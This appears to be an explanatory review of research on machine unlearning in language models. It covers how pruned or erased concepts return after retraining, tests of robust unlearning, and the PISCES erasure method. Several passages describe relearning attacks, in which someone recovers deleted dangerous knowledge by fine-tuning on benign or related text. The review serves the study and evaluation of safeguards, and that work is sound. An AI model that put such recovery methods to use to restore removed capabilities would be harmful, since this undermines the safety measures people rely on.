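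The framework is still a plan. The paper describes its tests on three safety problems as proposed experiments and the work as "not a finished system", although the abstract says "we evaluate the framework". The Foresight Institute's *An Automated Interpretability-Driven System for Model Auditing and Control* (2026) lists the project under AI for Security in Berlin and also describes a system that Barez and his colleagues "will build".

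## How did his work on removing knowledge from models begin, and how far has it spread?

Barez had already co-written a paper on the side effects of rewriting single facts in a model. In January 2024, Michelle Lo, then at Imperial College London, and colleagues asked whether a whole concept stays deleted when someone trains the model further. The project came out of Apart Lab. Lo is the first author, and the paper lists Lo and Barez as equal contributors.

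### Deleting place names

Lo and colleagues used three small language models: DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), DistilGPT2, with 82 million, and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but their results cover 12 layers, which fits the smallest version, with about 124 million. They first trained each model to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous, making three passes through the data.

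Next they ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words. If q is a neuron's average activation, then

score = |q(place names) − q(other words)|.

A neuron whose activation averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7. The score is the absolute difference between the two averages, so a neuron that is less active on place names than on other words can rank just as high.

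Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero. They then retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs, repeating the ranking along the way to see where the concept had gone.

Pruning cut DistilBERT's F1 for all names from 0.937 to 0.034, but retraining brought it back to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight. The concept also seemed to have moved between layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that ranked high for place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the fourth layer had the largest, at 20%. DistilGPT2 changed in a similar way, while in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly over the layers.

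The neurons that took over the concept tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. One originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and "Bronze" was back. Lo and colleagues concluded that the neuron now carried both its old concept and the new one, though most of the new words are nationalities rather than places.

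### Had the knowledge survived?

The pruning removed much more than place names. Places make up about 30% of the names in the English test set, so a model that had lost only those would still have scored far above 0.034. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names instead, overall F1 fell to 0.037, almost the same. Zeroing half of DistilBERT seems to have left it unable to do the task, whichever concept they used to choose the half.

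DistilGPT2 has a different problem. There, Lo and colleagues also tried pruning the same number of neurons at random.

| Stage | F1, concept neurons pruned | F1, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Removing the neurons ranked most important for the task did much less damage than removing random ones, which suggests that the ranking hadn't found the neurons that matter most. A more favorable explanation is that the pruning was precise and hurt only place names, but the paper doesn't give DistilGPT2's score on place names alone. It also doesn't give a random comparison for DistilBERT, which had the steepest fall. An appendix table that might have helped repeats recall and F1 figures from a DistilBERT run, apparently by mistake.

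Both versions of DistilGPT2 ended with a higher F1 than they started with, so the extra training improved the model as well as repairing it. Training an unpruned model for the same eight epochs would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to recovery.

The evidence about where the concept went is also weaker than it looks, because the measure ranks neurons against one another, and some must come top even if none responds much to place names. Pruned neurons no longer respond to anything, so they presumably drop to the bottom and raise the other neurons' ranks, regardless of what those neurons have learned. In the paper's own check of the measure, a neuron with the highest possible score responded most to "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe".

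DistilBERT regained its ability to recognise place names. In one run, its F1 on them fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs of retraining. But the retraining data contained more than 7,000 labelled place names, so the model could have learned them afresh. Two epochs isn't especially fast either, since the first round of training took only three. To tell surviving knowledge from new knowledge, Lo and colleagues would have had to leave place names out of the retraining data or compare the model with one that had never learned them.

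The difference matters for safety because an attacker who can recover dangerous facts by training the model on something harmless gains far more than one who has to supply those facts and so already has them.

Lo and colleagues list other limits. Models of different sizes and designs may recover differently, and the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is uncertain because both measures vary widely. Their method of checking neurons one by one also wouldn't work on a large scale.

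### Two papers from MATS

In February 2024, a month after Lo's paper, Lynch, Guo and other researchers at MATS published related results in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They examined a model that another group had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model passed that group's own test, but it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model did. The training had also unintentionally removed some of its knowledge of related subjects.

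That October, Deeb and Roger published *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), which describes a test that deals with the main weakness in Lo's experiment. They retrain a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then ask it about the others, which nobody could guess from the first group. If the model gets those right, it must still have had them. With the unlearning methods of the time, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

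Researchers on image models had measured forgetting by how long a model takes to relearn something since at least 2020, before any of these papers. Lo and colleagues added an attempt to trace a concept to the neurons where it returned.

### From three authors to nineteen

A year after Lo's paper, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning may work for removing particular data but can't be enough on its own to control what a model can do.

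A company asked to delete someone's records knows which examples to remove, but there is no such list for a dangerous ability. A model that has lost its knowledge of software exploits might work them out again from basic programming, which a useful model has to keep. Testing whether the model still repeats the deleted material would not detect this.

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Security engineers need to know how an attack works, and a model without information about a vulnerability may fail to avoid it in the code it writes, so deleting that information can weaken a safeguard. Repeated deletion is a further problem because each new request starts with a model that earlier deletions have already damaged.

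Even removing data, the easier case, poses a legal difficulty. Privacy law treats data as either deleted or not, while the available tests give only a probability. Barez and his co-authors still consider data removal the most practical use of unlearning, and recommend looking for other ways to control models' abilities.

The paper distinguishes persuasively between data and abilities, but it reports no experiments, and some of its claims go beyond its sources. It cites Lo's paper four times. Two citations are for the speed of relearning, which is reasonable. A third puts Lo's paper among studies of vision models, although Lo worked only with text. The fourth is for the claim that models may develop "compensatory behaviors that create new safety risks", which Lo's experiment on place names can't support.

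Lo had two co-authors, while the new paper has 19 authors, including Philip Torr, Robert Trager, David Krueger, Mor Geva, and researchers from MIT, Mila in Montreal and the British government's AI institute. None of Barez's eight listed mentees is an author, though the paper also cites Alex Foote's work on neurons.

The long author list reflects Barez's contacts more than it shows who did the work. According to the contribution statement, Barez had the idea, led the project and wrote most of the text, while Tingchen Fu and Ameya Prabhu contributed substantially to two sections. Nine others gave feedback or advice, or helped with editing. The statement lists no role for the remaining seven, including Torr and Trager.

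One of the nine, Stephen Casper, had co-written the Harry Potter study with the MATS fellows, so the two lines of work were connected by then. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group of 37 authors, also covers the limits of using unlearning for privacy, copyright and safety. The group includes Niloofar Mireshghallah, who commented on Barez's paper, but not Barez himself.

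### A more precise deletion

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried to remove one concept, leave the rest alone, and make the removal last, which Lo's pruning had failed to do. Barez is the fourth of five authors. The first and last, Yoav Gur-Arieh and Geva, are at Tel Aviv University, so Barez probably joined a project of Geva's group.

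Their method, PISCES, edits parts of neurons instead of deleting whole ones. In each layer of a language model, every neuron has a fixed list of numbers, v, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation, a:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

One v may contribute to several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split it into features. It selects features that push the model towards words about the target, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. Wherever one of these features is strong enough in a v, PISCES changes the feature's value to a negative number, rebuilds the v and puts it back in the model. The change is permanent, and the neuron keeps its other functions.

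Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and guns, in a small Gemma 2 model and a larger Llama 3.1 model. They asked 50 questions about each concept and had another language model mark the answers. They also asked about related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. Using Deeb and Roger's method, they then retrained the models on text about the concept that left out anything that answered the test questions.

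The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. RMU scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, ELM trains a small update to change what the model writes about it, and MEMIT rewrites individual facts. A fifth method, AlphaEdit, did worse than PISCES on every measure.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Related subjects | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
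| Gemma 2 | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |

On Llama, RMU does almost as well as PISCES before retraining, but nearly all the removed knowledge comes back afterward. With PISCES, about two thirds comes back, which is better but still a lot to recover from text that doesn't contain the answers. On Gemma, MEMIT resists retraining as well as PISCES does, probably because it damages the model so badly. The model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell to 57% of the original after MEMIT, compared with 97% after PISCES.

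PISCES can only remove a concept that has a clear feature in the autoencoder. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball and less well on uranium, which is closer to what a safety team would want to remove. Removing uranium as a topic also isn't the same as removing the ability to do something dangerous with it. PISCES needed the least computing of the five methods when removing several concepts at once, but that comparison leaves out the large amount of computing needed to train the autoencoders.

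Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Lo's paper as one of several showing that deletion is often shallow. They took their relearning test from Deeb and Roger.

### How researchers used this work in 2026

Of the 2026 papers discussed here, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) engages most with Barez's work. It cites the open-problems paper for the common beliefs that unlearning depends on where a model stores knowledge and on how far that knowledge is mixed up with everything else. Others had tested the first belief in controlled experiments, so Wybitul and colleagues tested the second.

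They trained six models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small reserved portion of the network. The longer they did this, the more separate biology became from other subjects. They then used three methods to make each model forget biology. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of biology forgotten. Under the third, the difference was small and uncertain.

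The citation is substantive, because the study tests an idea that the open-problems paper discussed but did not test. But Wybitul and colleagues call the idea long-held and took their training method from other researchers, so they could have done the study without Barez's paper. Two of the three also work at Oxford, so the citation is weaker evidence that his work has spread widely.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) cite PISCES only in passing, in an appendix to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. Their experiment is more relevant to Lo's than this suggests, because it includes the comparison missing from Lo's. They taught tiny networks to recognise several logical rules, erased one, and retrained the networks with or without examples of that rule.

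The result depended on how they had erased the rule. When they subtracted the change in the weights that learning the rule produces, training on the other rules alone brought it back in 83% of cases, usually within about 14 rounds. The weights moved almost straight back towards their old values. Training on the other rules never brought the rule back if they had instead erased it by training a new network to copy the old one without it. Knowledge can therefore survive deletion and return without being taught again, at least in a network small enough to inspect completely.

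For relearning itself, researchers often cite the MATS papers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) credits Deeb and Roger and three other groups with reporting the effect, but not Lo, whose paper came out nine months before Deeb and Roger's. It finds that text with a similar sentence structure to the deleted material brings it back more reliably than text on the same topic. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites Deeb and Roger, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites Lynch and colleagues. One likely reason for citing the MATS papers is that they provided reusable tests, while Lo's paper mainly described what happened inside three small models.

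Other groups have reached similar findings without citing Barez. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget a category, such as aeroplanes. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten category fell to zero. But when they trained a simple new classifier on the model's internal activations, it identified the category 92% of the time, close to the original 94%.

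That is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks, because they also got 77% with a model that had never been trained on the category. Most of what the new classifier used was therefore general knowledge of images, which would help a model learn the category for the first time. Lo's DistilBERT may have recovered partly for the same reason, since it had been trained on a great deal of text before it was trained to label names.

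Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, also compare unlearned image models with models trained without the deleted data. They find that two models can give the same answers right after deletion but behave differently when training resumes. They also prove that removing even a tiny part of the data can lead a retrained model to learn a feature the original never had, so erasing old features isn't always enough. Amartya Sanyal was one of the 19 people who wrote the open-problems paper, but the 2026 paper doesn't cite it.
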